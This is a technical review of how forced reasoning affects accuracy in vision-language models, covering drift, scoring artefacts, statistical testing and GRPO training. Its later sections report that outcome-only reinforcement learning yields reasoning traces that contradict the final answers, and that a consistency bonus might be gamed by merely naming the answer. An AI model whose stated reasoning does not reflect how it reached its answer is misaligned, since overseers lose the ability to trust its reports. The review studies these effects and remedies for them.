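If a reasoning trace drifts, the model might have had the right answer partway through. Tian, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *More Thought, Less Accuracy?*, tested this on three models trained to reason about images: R1-OneVision, VLAA-Thinker and Vision-R1. They cut the traces at commas, full stops or line breaks and asked the models to answer immediately.

Accuracy rose early in the trace, then levelled off and sometimes fell. On MMStar and HallusionBench, which depend heavily on the image, accuracy ended more than two points below its peak. That loss almost cancelled the earlier gain, so full reasoning was about as accurate as direct answering on these benchmarks. The models lost accuracy by reasoning for too long, so the decline does not show that reasoning is worse than answering directly.

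Tian and colleagues had GPT-5 classify the wrong answers Vision-R1 gave after full reasoning. GPT-5 attributed 55.23% to perception, 33.05% to logic and the rest to missing knowledge. The researchers count an error as recoverable if Vision-R1 gave the right answer at any earlier stopping point. They report that 32.35% of perception errors are recoverable, but they also say that early stopping can correct most perception errors. The two statements agree only if 32.35% is a share of all errors, which would make about 59% of perception errors recoverable.

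Both figures overstate what early stopping can achieve, and Tian and colleagues call the measure loose. A model that guessed independently among four options at five stopping points would be right at least once 76% of the time. Real answers along one trace are less independent, but some would still be right by luck. Users would not know which stopping point to trust, and stopping early also loses answers that later steps would have corrected. The accuracy curve accounts for both effects, so the two-point decline is the better measure.

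*From Perception to Integration* (2026) fits a stopping rule on one half of MMStar and tests it on the other, so the rule could work in practice. Over both halves, Qwen3.5-9B's accuracy rose by 3 points, or 45 of 1,500 questions, while its average trace shrank from about 1,950 tokens to 255. Qwen3.5-4B saved about as many tokens, but its accuracy hardly changed. For the larger model, the later reasoning did more harm than good on this benchmark. The harm may not come from drift, since some long traces may never reach an answer.

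### Showing the image again

To test whether the decline comes from forgetting the image, Tian and colleagues reinserted the image at four points in the trace. In another version, they inserted a sentence such as "I need to see the image". Both caused an immediate jump in attention to the image. The table gives the resulting accuracy on two mathematics benchmarks (WeMath and Geometry3k) and the two image-heavy ones.

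| Model | Benchmark | Ordinary reasoning | Sentence added | Image repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VLAA-Thinker | WeMath | 41.5% | 41.8% | 42.3% |
| VLAA-Thinker | Geometry3k | 50.6% | 50.7% | 51.1% |
| VLAA-Thinker | MMStar | 49.7% | 51.1% | 52.9% |
| VLAA-Thinker | HallusionBench | 54.7% | 55.2% | 56.2% |
| Vision-R1 | WeMath | 41.6% | 42.1% | 42.5% |
| Vision-R1 | Geometry3k | 49.0% | 49.7% | 50.5% |
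| Vision-R1 | MMStar | 61.4% | 61.8% | 62.1% |
| Vision-R1 | HallusionBench | 49.5% | 50.5% | 51.8% |

Repeating the image helped in all eight cases, by about 1.4 points on average. VLAA-Thinker gained more on the image-heavy benchmarks, as the forgetting account predicts. Vision-R1 did not clearly follow this pattern, since it gained more on Geometry3k than on MMStar.

Tian and colleagues conclude that forgetting the image is the fundamental cause holding back multimodal reasoning, but an average gain of 1.4 points is too small to support that. They also didn't try inserting a blank or unrelated image, which would show whether the interruption itself helps.

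Lyu and colleagues, by contrast, found that models attended to the image almost as much in traces that ended with the planted false answer as in traces that recovered. They even focused on the right object. MiMo-VL-7B's attention was 3.9 times as dense on that object as on the rest of the image when it accepted the false statement, and 3.8 times when it recovered. Doubling the attention to the image in two models changed recovery rates by between −2.7 and +4.7 points.

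These models attended to the relevant object and still followed the text. But Lyu and colleagues measured attention only over the first 100 tokens after the false statement, so they can't rule out that attention to the object fades over a trace of several thousand tokens.

Adding "Let me check this condition against the image" after the false statement worked somewhat better, raising recovery on photographs by 2 to 15 points for all ten models. But it also led some models to treat true statements as doubtful, and on charts Qwen3.6-35B got wrong about a fifth of the questions it had answered correctly without the added sentence.

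### Changing only the final answer

*The Image Still Has a Say* keeps the whole reasoning trace and changes only how the model reads it when answering. The researchers first studied questions that Qwen2.5-VL-7B had answered wrongly after reasoning, and measured each option's probability at five points in the trace. In 33.8% of these errors, the model had settled on its wrong option by the midpoint. On average, the right option was slightly more probable than the wrong one before the trace began (0.285 against 0.268), but the wrong one led by the same margin after the first quarter.

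They then replaced the image with a blank, blurred or unrelated one, keeping the text fixed. The drop in an option's probability shows how much the real image supports that option. For the right option, this support grew from 0.036 at the start of the trace to 0.074 at the end, while for the wrong option it fell from 0.026 to 0.015. In these cases, the image favoured the right answer more strongly by the end of the trace, but the text outweighed it.

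While the model writes its final answer, the repair method shifts attention from the words tied to the chosen option and the last piece of reasoning to the quarter of the image that seems most relevant to the question. It moves up to 60% of the attention on those words, but no more than a fifth of the total attention.

Accuracy improved in all 30 combinations of six models and five benchmarks, by 2.6 points on average. The models came from the Qwen2.5-VL, InternVL3 and LLaVA-OneVision families and had 7 to 72 billion parameters. Controls on Qwen2.5-VL-7B help explain the improvement.

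| Change when the model answers | Gain over the original answer, in points |
|---|---|
| Answer again from the same trace | +0.4 |
| Move attention to a random quarter of the image | +0.4 |
| Reduce attention to the text only | +1.4 |
| Move attention to the whole image | +1.6 |
| Move attention to the most relevant quarter | +3.2 |

Asking again and moving attention to random parts of the image both had almost no effect, so the gain depends on which visual content receives attention. The full gain of 3.2 points may be slightly overstated, because the same scores appear in a comparison of settings on the questions used for tuning.

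This is the clearest evidence that a trace can override usable visual information, but it also shows that the effect is limited. With Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the method corrected 7.2% to 17.8% of the wrong answers, depending on the benchmark, and made 1.4% to 3.4% of the right ones wrong. In a separate measurement of the model's internal states, the image supported the right option more than the chosen one in only 61.3% of errors, so in many cases the model may have had no usable visual information to recover.

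### Other explanations for the loss

Besides changing what the model writes about the video, a reasoning prompt makes the output longer, adds instructions and moves the answer to the end. Any of these three changes could lower accuracy without drift, and the experiments differ in how many of them they hold constant.

| Comparison | Held constant | Changed |
|---|---|---|
| Direct and reasoning prompts (Luo and colleagues) | Model, video, question | Instructions, length, answer position, content of the text |
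| Early stop and full trace (Tian and colleagues) | Reasoning prompt, opening of the trace | Length, answer position, later content |
| Neutral and false opening sentences (Lyu and colleagues) | Instructions, position of the inserted sentence | Content of the sentence and of what follows |
| Answering again with and without moved attention (*The Image Still Has a Say*) | Instructions, whole trace, answer position | Attention during the answer |

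The number of instructions in the prompt is a serious alternative explanation for Luo and colleagues' results. Their direct prompt asked only for an answer in tags. Their reasoning prompt told the model to think like "a human pondering deeply", talk to itself with phrases such as "Hmm" and "wait", and put its reasoning and answer in separate tags, and it encouraged the model to check its own reasoning. A small model may lose accuracy just from trying to follow all these instructions. The average loss that Zhong and colleagues measured disappeared after training that also rewarded the required format, which fits this explanation. Early stopping avoids most of the problem because the model has already received the reasoning prompt when it is stopped, but it explains only the decline in accuracy after the peak.

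The effect of length is harder to separate from that of drift. Lyu and colleagues' neutral sentence controls for extra text, but it is too short to show much about the effect of 300 words. Early stopping removes both length and content, so it can't separate their effects. A better control would replace the trace with true but irrelevant text of the same length. If accuracy fell as much as with the model's own reasoning, length would be enough to explain the loss.

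It is also unclear whether the answer's position affects accuracy. Answering again from the same trace gained only 0.4 points, but the answer still came at the end. Testing the effect of position requires the answer-first prompt, which puts the answer before the reasoning.

All of this evidence comes from still images, except for Luo and colleagues' own comparison. In video, a model must also find the right moment, so a trace can go wrong by describing a real event from the wrong part of the clip. To test drift on video, a tester could take questions that a model answers correctly without reasoning but wrongly with it. The tester would correct the first false statement about the video in each trace and let the model continue from there. The model should also continue from the uncorrected statement, because some answers will change by chance. If drift caused the loss, the model should reach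 the right answer much more often from the corrected traces than from the uncorrected ones.

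## Scoring both conditions without creating a false difference

Part of a measured drop in accuracy under forced reasoning can come from the scoring. A direct response is usually a single letter, but a reasoned response is a long text in which a program has to find the letter. If the program misses the letter more often in reasoned responses and counts each miss as wrong, reasoning will look worse than it is.

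Fan and colleagues ran into this problem when they compared the two prompts on Video-MME. They drew equal numbers of questions from the 12 task types, 300 in total for Qwen2.5-VL-32B and 396 for the 7B version. Each model answered its questions under four conditions: direct, reasoning first, answer first, and direct without the video.

### How a program finds the letter

The strict scorer applies three rules in order. It looks for a letter after "Answer:", then for a line that starts with a lone letter followed by a bracket, full stop or colon, then for a lone letter at the very end. If all three fail, the response counts as wrong. The permissive scorer adds a fourth rule, which takes the last standalone A, B, C or D anywhere in the response. The two scorers would score these endings to the kitchen question differently.

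| End of the response | Strict | Permissive |
|---|---|---|
| "Answer: B" | B | B |
| "She takes option B, the milk carton, from the fridge." | No letter | B |
| "None of the options A, B, C or D fits the video." | No letter | D |

The parse rate is the share of responses from which the program can extract an answer.

| Model | Scorer | Direct | Reasoning first | Answer first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
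| 32B | Strict | 100% | 87.3% | 100% |
| 32B | Permissive | 100% | 99.7% | 100% |
| 7B | Strict | 100% | 96.0% | 90.7% |
| 7B | Permissive | 100% | 99.5% | 99.2% |

Long responses give a model more chances to depart from the format. It may discuss several options, end with an option's text instead of its letter, or conclude that no option fits. It may also reach the token limit before it finishes. *Finding Answers in Thought Matters* (Jo, Lee and colleagues, 2025) found that 2.8% to 6.8% of responses from five reasoning-trained text models were still unfinished at 4,096 tokens. Length isn't the only cause, though. The 7B model's answer-first responses failed the strict scorer more often than its reasoning-first ones, even though the prompt told it to begin with the letter.

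*Right Answer, Wrong Score* (Molfese, Moroni et al., 2025) compared pattern matching with human readers on the responses of eight small text models. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.98 when the prompt fixed the answer format and 0.84 when it asked for a chain of thought. On one set of exam questions, average accuracy under pattern matching was 57.7% with the fixed format and 57.6% with chain of thought. When a language model trained to extract answers was used on the same responses, the averages were 58.0% and 60.3%, a gain of about two points that pattern matching missed.

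### A loss that turns into a gain

The table gives the number of correct answers Fan and colleagues counted under each rule. The "readable" rows include only questions where the strict scorer found a letter in all four conditions.

| Model | Questions | Scorer | Right, direct | Right, reasoning | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | All 396 | Strict | 234 | 205 | −7.32 |
| 7B | All 396 | Permissive | 234 | 211 | −5.81 |
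| 7B | 343 readable | Strict | 205 | 186 | −5.54 |
| 32B | All 300 | Strict | 185 | 169 | −5.33 |
| 32B | All 300 | Permissive | 185 | 178 | −2.33 |
| 32B | 262 readable | Strict | 161 | 169 | +3.05 |

The 7B model scores lower with reasoning than without it under every scoring rule, and missed answer letters can't explain the whole drop. The strict scorer found no letter in 16 of the model's reasoned responses. Even if all 16 had contained the right answer, the model would have had 221 right answers with reasoning and 234 without it, a drop of 3.3 percentage points.

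Whether reasoning appears to help or hurt the 32B model depends on how we score 38 reasoned responses that have no readable answer letter. Every response in the other three conditions had one, so the 262 readable questions are those on which the reasoned response could be parsed. On these, reasoning leads by 8 correct answers. On the other 38, the direct prompt got 24 right and reasoning got none, because the strict scorer counts a missing letter as wrong. The net difference is 8 − 24 = −16 answers, which is the loss of 5.33 points.

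The gain of 3.05 points is a selection effect, because it counts only the questions where the reasoning condition produced a letter. If the model tends to end without a letter when it can't settle on an option, dropping those questions removes many of its failures. The dropped questions weren't especially hard under the direct prompt, where the model got 63% of them right, compared with 61% of the rest.

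The permissive scorer found a letter in 37 of the 38 responses, but only 9 of those letters were right, which is about what guessing would give. Fan and colleagues nevertheless describe them as mostly correct. Either the last letter in the text was often not the one the model meant, or the model had no answer. Reasoning would match direct answering if 16 of the 38 responses actually contained the right answer. Reading the responses by hand would determine how many do more reliably than either scorer.

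### Choosing a scoring rule

Fan and colleagues prefer the strict scorer because the permissive one turns refusals into letters, as it often did when they swapped the videos. Piercy, Chan and Dyanatkar (2026), in *What Does Multiple Choice Actually Measure?*, recommend permissive extraction because a strict scorer can reject answers for their formatting. When they ran Gemini 3.6 Flash without video on QBench-Video, a test of judging video quality, the benchmark's own scorer gave it 17.3%, far below the 37.3% expected from guessing. The scorer accepted only a bare letter, and 562 of the 868 responses had put the letter in brackets. A more tolerant scorer gave the same responses 50.8%.

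These recommendations conflict less than they seem to, because a scorer can accept a clearly chosen letter in any format without guessing when there is none. The scorer in *TRACE* (2026), a benchmark for streaming video, comes close to this. It removes hidden reasoning, accepts one explicit option label in several formats, and doesn't mistake the article "A" for an option. It also rejects any response with two different labels, even if the response mentions one only to rule it out. This rule would penalise forced reasoning heavily if it covered the whole visible trace, so a tester should apply it only to the final answer.

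Jo and colleagues instead give the model its own response followed by "Answer:" and let it answer again. Qwen3-32B scored 87.1% on a text benchmark with this method, compared with 82.1% with the best extraction rule. The method suits unfinished responses, but the model may also correct its answer. Using it only on reasoned responses would give only the reasoning condition a second attempt.

Format failures can also lower scores for direct answering. In *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026) asked text models to put their answers in a box. On school mathematics, a Qwen model with 125 billion parameters left out the box in 81% of its direct answers, so a scorer that required the box would have greatly exaggerated the model's gain from reasoning.

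### Direct answers that contain reasoning

Ariel and colleagues also found that many models reason even when told to give only the answer. When explicitly forbidden to show any working, 29 open text models still wrote more than 16 tokens about a third of the time on school mathematics. A direct-answer condition like this already includes part of the effect that the comparison is meant to measure.

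To prevent this, Ariel and colleagues wrote the opening of the answer for the model and stopped the model after 16 tokens. On competition mathematics, Qwen4-Max, a commercial model tested with its reasoning mode switched off, scored 2.7 points higher with reasoning than with ordinary direct answers, and 16.0 points higher than with these forced ones. Starting a model's reply can change its answer, so the forced version isn't a neutral baseline either.

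A model has less reason to write out calculations for a video question with four options. The strict scorer extracted an answer from every direct response in Fan and colleagues' study, but some of those responses may still have been long, because a long response can also end in "Answer: B". A tester should count the direct responses longer than 16 tokens and read a sample.

### What the model can answer without the video

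Without video, the 32B model scored 42% and the 7B model 37%, compared with 25% for guessing. Relative to this baseline, video added only about 20 and 22 points to their direct scores, so a change of 5 or 7 points is larger relative to that gain than to a score of 60%.

Newer benchmarks have the same weakness. Piercy and colleagues found that Gemini 3.6 Flash scored 26.7% on Video-MME-v2 without video, where guessing gives 12.8%. A simple program that used no model, only the wording of the questions and options, scored 19.9%. Gemini scored at chance when it was shown the video but not the question and options, so its above-chance score without video came from the text and not from a preference for certain letters.

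Fan and colleagues also compared the prompts on only the questions each model had got wrong without video. The 32B model had 174 such questions and got one more right with reasoning than with direct answering. The 7B model had 250 and got six fewer right with reasoning. Most of the 7B model's loss, 17 to 23 answers depending on the scorer, must therefore come from the 146 questions it had got right without video.

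However, this comparison favours reasoning. The no-video run used the direct prompt, so the direct prompt is also likely to do badly with video on the questions that run got wrong. A fairer test would select questions using another model's answers without video. Running both prompts without video would show whether reasoning lowers accuracy in that condition too.

### What the answer-first prompt controls

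With the answer-first prompt, the 32B model scored about 2 points above direct answering, which is within the margin of error. The 7B model scored 0.76 points below direct answering under the permissive scorer and 3.79 points below under the strict scorer, which missed 37 of the model's answer letters.

The direct and answer-first responses both put the letter first, so their similar scores under the permissive scorer aren't evidence against a pure effect of the answer's position, although Fan and colleagues take them as such. The similar scores suggest that the longer instructions do little harm by themselves. The effect of position appears when answer-first responses are compared with reasoning-first ones. With reasoning first, the 7B model got 20 fewer answers right under the permissive scorer and 14 fewer under the strict one.

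Writing a trace before the answer letter seems to lower the score, but this comparison can't separate the effect of the trace's content from that of its length either. The answer-first prompt also differs in how hard it is to follow, as the 37 missed letters suggest.

### McNemar's exact test

McNemar's exact test counts only the questions that the model answers correctly under one prompt and incorrectly under the other. If the prompts were equally good, each of these questions would be equally likely to favour either prompt, like a fair coin toss. The test calculates the probability of a split at least as uneven as the observed one under that assumption. The χ² version used earlier for planted cues approximates the exact test and also counts only questions of this kind.

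Suppose that reasoning makes 8 right answers wrong and 2 wrong answers right. Ten tosses have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible sequences. Of these, 1 has no heads, 10 have one and 45 have two, so the chance of two heads or fewer is 56/1,024. Doubling this to include equally uneven splits in the other direction gives

p = 2 × 56 / 1,024 ≈ 0.11.

A net loss of six answers is not significant here. If reasoning had made six answers wrong and corrected none, the net loss would be the same, but p would be 2 × 1/64 ≈ 0.03. A report should therefore give both counts, not just the difference.

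Fan and colleagues give only the p-values, but the counts can be estimated from them. The 7B model's net loss of 29 answers with p = 0.003 implies that about 90 answers changed, roughly 60 from right to wrong and 30 from wrong to right. For the 32B model, a net loss of 16 with p = 0.048 implies somewhat fewer than 60 changes. Reasoning therefore corrected a fair number of answers in both models, which the net losses don't show.

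### Holm's correction for several tests

When there is no real difference, a test at the 5% level gives a significant result one time in twenty. With four independent tests, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 19%. Holm's correction keeps that chance at 5% or below. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and multiplies the first by the number of tests, the second by one less, and so on. It then raises any adjusted value that is smaller than the one before it to match.

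Fan and colleagues corrected for multiple comparisons across four tests under the strict scorer. Two tests compared the prompts, one for each model, and the other two checked whether accuracy fell steadily from real to black frames. Four kinds of frames can be ordered in 24 ways, so even a perfect decline gives p = 1/24, or 0.042.

| Test | p | Multiplied by | Product | Adjusted p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
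| Prompts, 7B | 0.003 | 4 | 0.012 | 0.012 |
| Frames, first model | 0.042 | 3 | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| Frames, second model | 0.042 | 2 | 0.083 | 0.125 |
| Prompts, 32B | 0.048 | 1 | 0.048 | 0.125 |

Only the 7B model's loss remains significant. The 32B result fails because it is ranked after two tests that could not have passed in their positions, since the smallest p-value they can produce is 1/24. If the family had contained only the two prompt comparisons, the adjusted p-values would have been 0.006 and 0.048, and both would have passed.

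The choice of scorer matters just as much. Under the permissive scorer, the 7B model's p-value is 0.019, which rises to 0.077 when corrected for four tests but only to about 0.04 when corrected for two. A tester should choose the scorer and the set of tests to correct for before seeing any results.

### No significant difference does not mean no difference

Under the permissive scorer, the 32B model loses 2.33 points (p = 0.43), with a 90% confidence interval from a loss of 6.33 points to a gain of 1.67. This interval includes losses that most testers would care about, so the result doesn't show that the two prompts are equally good.

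To show that two prompts are practically equal, a tester first decides how large a difference would matter, say 5 points either way. The prompts count as equivalent if the whole 90% interval for the difference lies within that margin, and this one does not. Fan and colleagues used a 5-point margin, but they chose it afterwards and rightly do not claim equivalence.

Running all 2,700 questions would narrow the interval from 4 points either side of the estimate to roughly 1.4, if about a fifth of the answers changed between right and wrong, as they seem to have done here. The interval would be somewhat wider in practice because Video-MME has three questions about each video, and a model that misreads a video may get all three wrong. Piercy and colleagues allow for this by resampling whole videos when they calculate their intervals.

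### How far the result reaches

The evidence for the 7B model's loss is strong for the questions tested, but the study covers one model family, one reasoning prompt and at most 15% of one benchmark. The 32B model ran with its weights compressed to 4 bits, while the 7B model ran at 16 bits, and the two answered different numbers of questions. The gap between their results therefore can't be attributed to size alone.

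Fan and colleagues disclose that they also chose the strict scorer as their main one after seeing the data. The 7B model's loss remains significant after their correction for four tests only under that scorer. They haven't checked either scorer against Video-MME's official one, and they regard doing so as the most important next step.

### Confidence after a trace

Some testers also record how confident a model is, usually as the probability it gives to its answer. Welch, Konuk and Smith (2026), in *The Cost of Reasoning*, tested whether this probability still separates right answers from wrong ones after a trace. They discarded the least confident answers first and measured how quickly the error rate fell. Their score, the prediction rejection ratio, is

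PRR = gain over random discarding / gain of a perfect ordering,

where each gain is an area between two error curves. A PRR of 1 means that every wrong answer goes first, and 0 means that confidence is no better than chance.

On MathVista, asking Qwen3-VL-8B to reason raised its accuracy from 63.6% to 70.4% but roughly halved the PRR of its answer probability, from 0.432 to 0.219. The reasoning-trained version reached 80.3% accuracy, but its PRR was only 0.011, so its confidence was almost useless for finding its mistakes.

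Welch and colleagues' explanation for this is that the model settles on an answer in the trace before giving it, so the probability measures how well the answer agrees with the trace.

This was tested on 3,900 responses to open questions about images, all with traces that mentioned the final answer. Masking every mention and recalculating the probability of the same answer raised the PRR from 0.141 to 0.475, close to the 0.498 without reasoning. Masking the same number of random tokens raised it only to 0.210. This is good evidence that the mentions inflate confidence, at least for short open answers. On MathVista, random masking did much more damage, probably because it removed parts of the calculation.

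A confidence score from a direct answer measures something different from one taken after a reasoning trace, so a rise from the first to the second is not evidence that reasoning made the model more reliable. VideoAuto-R1's stopping rule avoids this problem by using the confidence of the first answer, which the model gives before it generates a trace.

Agreement between repeated samples was more reliable with reasoning. Welch and colleagues drew ten responses per question and used the share that gave the most common answer as the confidence score. On MathVista, the score's PRR rose from 0.345 to 0.684 with reasoning. It fell from 0.525 to 0.264 on a task of naming pet breeds, where reasoning also lowered accuracy slightly, so the score isn't reliable on every task. It also requires ten responses per question instead of one.

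### What to report

A report that compares forced reasoning with direct answering should state:

- the exact model version, numerical precision, frame sampling, decoding settings and full text of both prompts
- the extraction rules, when the tester chose them, and how often they agree with people on a sample from each condition
- the parse rate in each condition, and accuracy with unreadable responses counted as wrong
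- any score for readable responses only as a secondary figure, with the number dropped
- the share of direct responses longer than a few words
- accuracy without the video under both prompts, and with the answer-first prompt
- how many answers reasoning corrected and how many it made wrong, with a confidence interval for the difference
- every test in the family used for correction
- whether any confidence score comes from before or after the trace

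## Training for correct answers and rewarding consistent reasoning

Zhao and colleagues attribute the mismatches between traces and answers in the open models they tested to reinforcement learning. Comparing finished models can't establish whether reinforcement learning is the cause, so several groups, including theirs, have tracked models during training. Some have also tried to fix the mismatches by rewarding consistent reasoning.

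### How GRPO learns from a group of answers

The usual training method is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The model answers the same question several times with random sampling. A program gives each response a reward r, usually 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, sometimes with a little extra for the right format. The software then computes each response's advantage:

A = (r − mean) / std,

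where mean and std are the average and standard deviation of the rewards in the group. Training makes every token of a response with a positive advantage more probable, and every token of a response with a negative advantage less probable. Most versions also subtract a KL penalty, which grows as the model's token probabilities move away from those of a frozen copy of the starting model.

Suppose a model gives four responses to the kitchen question, where the right answer is B, the milk carton. The mean reward and the standard deviation are both 0.5.

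| Trace argues for | Answer | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Milk carton | B, milk carton | 1 | +1 |
| Towel | B, milk carton | 1 | +1 |
| Towel | D, towel | 0 | −1 |
| Cup | A, cup | 0 | −1 |

The response whose reasoning supports the towel but whose answer is B gets the same advantage as the sound response, because the reward doesn't depend on the reasoning.

If the two towel traces have the same wording, training encourages that wording in one response and discourages it in the other, and the two effects cancel. Training still pushes the model towards answering B after arguing for the towel, which teaches it to disregard its trace. Training also encourages the trace about the milk carton, so GRPO can improve the reasoning as well. The balance between these effects presumably depends on how easily the model can recognise the answer without the reasoning.

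### Accuracy rises while agreement falls

In *Faithful GRPO*, Kancheti, Kanade and colleagues (2026) measured accuracy and consistency during training. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B on about 45,000 written traces and then ran GRPO on spatial questions for 1,000 steps. Average accuracy on seven benchmarks rose from 57.7% to 65.1%, while the share of responses whose trace didn't support the answer rose from 7.4% to 26.1%. On MindCube, which requires multi-step spatial reasoning, that share reached 57.1%.

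The gain in accuracy is smaller when measured against direct answering. Before this training, Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 59.7% with reasoning and 64.2% without it, so the trained model with reasoning was only about one point better than the untrained model without it.

Zhao and colleagues tracked training runs on three data mixtures, all starting from the same base model. As accuracy rose, the share of responses that were both correct and consistent often fell, even on ordinary prompts. Adding 2,100 geometry problems, which depend more on explicit reasoning, improved accuracy on most benchmarks but did not stop this decline. Results also varied between random seeds, sometimes more than between data mixtures, so small differences between training methods may be due to chance.

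In *GRPO-CARE*, Chen, Ge and colleagues (2026) found a similar problem on video. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 6,000 questions about household videos filmed from the wearer's point of view. Each question gives a goal, such as cleaning the sink, and asks what the person should do next. The hardest test level covers hobbies, recreation and work in unfamiliar places instead of kitchens. GRPO raised accuracy there from 31.3% to 46.7%, but only 57.9% of the trained model's traces supported their answers. In one example, the model reasons that the person should move a golf ball to the tee, then correctly answers that the person should hit the ball. They don't report how consistent the model was before training, so the result doesn't show whether training reduced consistency.

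Cao and colleagues collected the largest sample, about 719,000 responses from early, middle and late in the training of four Qwen models. Inconsistency between the reasoning trace and the final answer persisted throughout training and often grew. When the two disagreed, the answer was right more often than the trace's conclusion, as one would expect if GRPO teaches models to override bad reasoning.

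### A bonus from a slowly updated copy

Chen and colleagues' remedy, GRPO-CARE, gives a response a bonus when its reasoning trace makes the correct answer more likely. It uses a second copy of the model, called the reference model, whose weights move 0.5% of the way towards those of the model in training every ten steps. For each correct response, GRPO-CARE gives the reference model the question, the video and the trace, then records the probability that the reference model assigns to the answer, capped at 0.95. The response receives a bonus of 0.5 if this probability is no more than 0.01 below the average for the group's correct responses.

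If three correct responses have probabilities of 0.90, 0.84 and 0.30, the threshold is 0.67 and the third gets no bonus. All three share the same question, video and correct option, so their probabilities differ mainly because of the traces.

In the kitchen group, the bonus would raise the sound response's reward to 1.5. The advantages would become +1.35 for the sound response, +0.58 for the contradictory one and −0.96 for each of the two wrong ones. Training would still encourage the contradictory response, but less than before.

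GRPO-CARE also drops the KL penalty. Chen and colleagues argue that this penalty applies mostly to the reasoning trace, which is much longer than the answer, and so keeps the model from adjusting its reasoning to match its improved answers.

| Training | Traces that support the answer | Accuracy on the hardest level |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 57.9% | 46.7% |
| GRPO without the KL penalty | 70.0% | 51.3% |
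| Reward if the reference model reaches the right answer from the trace | 86.4% | 49.4% |
| GRPO-CARE | 82.4% | 53.4% |

The full method gains 24.5 points in consistency and 6.7 in accuracy over GRPO. Removing only the KL penalty gains 12.1 and 4.6 points, so the bonus accounts for about half of the consistency gain and less than a third of the accuracy gain. The slow updates to the reference model also seem to matter, since accuracy on the hardest level was no better than without any bonus when the reference model was frozen (51.1%) or was the current model itself (51.2%).

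Welch and colleagues found that mentions of the answer in a trace inflate a model's confidence in it, so a trace could also earn the bonus simply by naming the answer. GRPO-CARE may therefore reward a clear closing statement as much as a good argument. Results on text-only school mathematics suggest that its benefit goes beyond clearer closing statements. The untrained model scored 72.1%, compared with 74.1% after GRPO and 81.6% after GRPO-CARE. Models usually rely heavily on the written steps to solve such problems, but the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the bonus from that of removing the KL penalty.

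### Keeping the rewards for answers and consistency apart

Adding a consistency bonus to the answer reward can distort learning late in training, when most answers in a group are correct. Suppose all four kitchen responses answer B, but only two have traces that support it. With a bonus of 0.5, the rewards are 1.5, 1.5, 1 and 1, and the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. The last two responses are also correct, but because their traces contradict their answers, they now get the same advantage that wrong answers got before.

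CORA, the method of Cao and colleagues, computes two advantages and adds them with weights:

A = α × A(task) + β × A(consistency).

The task reward covers correctness and format. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B on mathematics and puzzles, α is 1 and β is 0.5. In the group where all four answers are correct, the advantages shrink to +0.5 and −0.5. If the consistency score is either 1 or 0, the sound response in the original kitchen group gets an advantage of +1.29, the contradictory one +0.13, and the wrong but consistent ones −0.71 each.

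The consistency score comes from a small classifier that Cao and colleagues trained on part of a set of about 90,000 responses labelled by GPT-5. The classifier matched GPT-5's labels on 87% of the held-out responses. Arrows in the table point from the plain GRPO result to the CORA result.

| Benchmark | Accuracy | Inconsistent responses | Accuracy when trace and answer agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| CV-Bench | 77.8% → 78.2% | 8.1% → 7.4% | 80.5% → 80.0% |
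| MathVision | 13.0% → 17.0% | 15.8% → 8.3% | 27.2% → 26.4% |
| MathVista | 67.9% → 69.3% | 9.9% → 6.5% | 74.8% → 73.2% |
| PuzzleVQA | 76.1% → 76.6% | 16.3% → 3.4% | 74.9% → 76.6% |
| AlgoPuzzleVQA | 31.3% → 31.8% | 12.5% → 2.5% | 32.2% → 32.7% |

Across the four models, inconsistency fell in 17 of 20 comparisons and accuracy rose in 15, but the two changes didn't always occur together. On PuzzleVQA, the smallest model's accuracy rose from 51.1% to 63.4% while 99.9% of its responses remained inconsistent, so consistent reasoning can't explain that gain.

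When Cao and colleagues added the rewards together instead, inconsistency on CV-Bench fell to 1.2%, but accuracy fell to 76.1%, below plain GRPO's. Accuracy was also lower than plain GRPO's, at 75.3%, when GPT-4o-mini replaced the classifier. Inconsistency was 6.0% in that case, and more responses were consistent but wrong.

Kancheti and colleagues also keep the advantages apart, but they set minimum standards for the reasoning. On average, 95% of correct answers should follow from their traces, and 95% of the visual statements in those traces should be true. A further standard applies to the boxes that the model draws around objects. Each standard has a weight λ, which the software updates after every batch:

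λ ← λ + 0.05 × (target − measured average).

If the target is 0.95 and only 75% of the correct answers follow from their traces, λ rises by 0.01. Once the model exceeds the target, λ falls, so training focuses on the standard the model is furthest from meeting. Scoring consistency only on correct responses keeps the model from meeting the target with wrong answers that agree with their traces.

| Reward design | Accuracy | Inconsistent responses |
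|---|---|---|
| Correct answers and format only | 65.2% | 26.1% |
| Consistency and box rewards added in | 65.0% | 4.2% |
| Consistency and box rewards multiplied in | 63.5% | 19.6% |
| Separate advantages, consistency only | 66.2% | 0.5% |
| Separate advantages, all standards, fixed weights | 66.3% | 1.1% |
| Separate advantages, all standards, changing weights | 67.2% | 1.7% |

The fixed weights alone reduced inconsistency to 1.1%, slightly lower than the changing weights did. The changing weights improved accuracy by less than a point, a difference that random variation between training runs could produce.

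Computing a separate advantage for each score puts the scores on a common scale, so a score with a small spread still affects training. Kancheti and colleagues argue that this lets a consistency score contribute even when it is the same for every response in a group. That can't be right, because each response's score then equals the group average, and its advantage is zero.

### Rewarding true statements about the video

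A consistent reasoning trace can still describe the image incorrectly. Kancheti and colleagues' method also raised the share of visual statements that a judge accepted, from 72.7% to 86.0%.

Luo and colleagues designed their visual evidence reward to counter visual thinking drift, in which the reasoning departs from what the video shows. Before training, a larger model, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, lists the visual details needed to answer each question about a video. In the kitchen example, it might list the open fridge and the carton in the woman's hand. During GRPO, a language model judges whether each trace refers properly to that evidence. A response earns an extra 0.3 if its trace does and its answer is correct. Errors in the larger model's description of the video therefore make the reward less reliable.

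The trained model, Video-VER, scored an average of 4.0 points higher across ten benchmarks than the original Qwen2.5-VL-7B did with reasoning. However, the original model scored lower with reasoning than when it answered directly, and much of Video-VER's gain makes up for that loss.

| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-VL-7B, direct | Qwen2.5-VL-7B, reasoning | Video-R1, reasoning | Video-VER, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
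| Video-MME | 59.2 | 54.7 | 59.3 | 59.3 |
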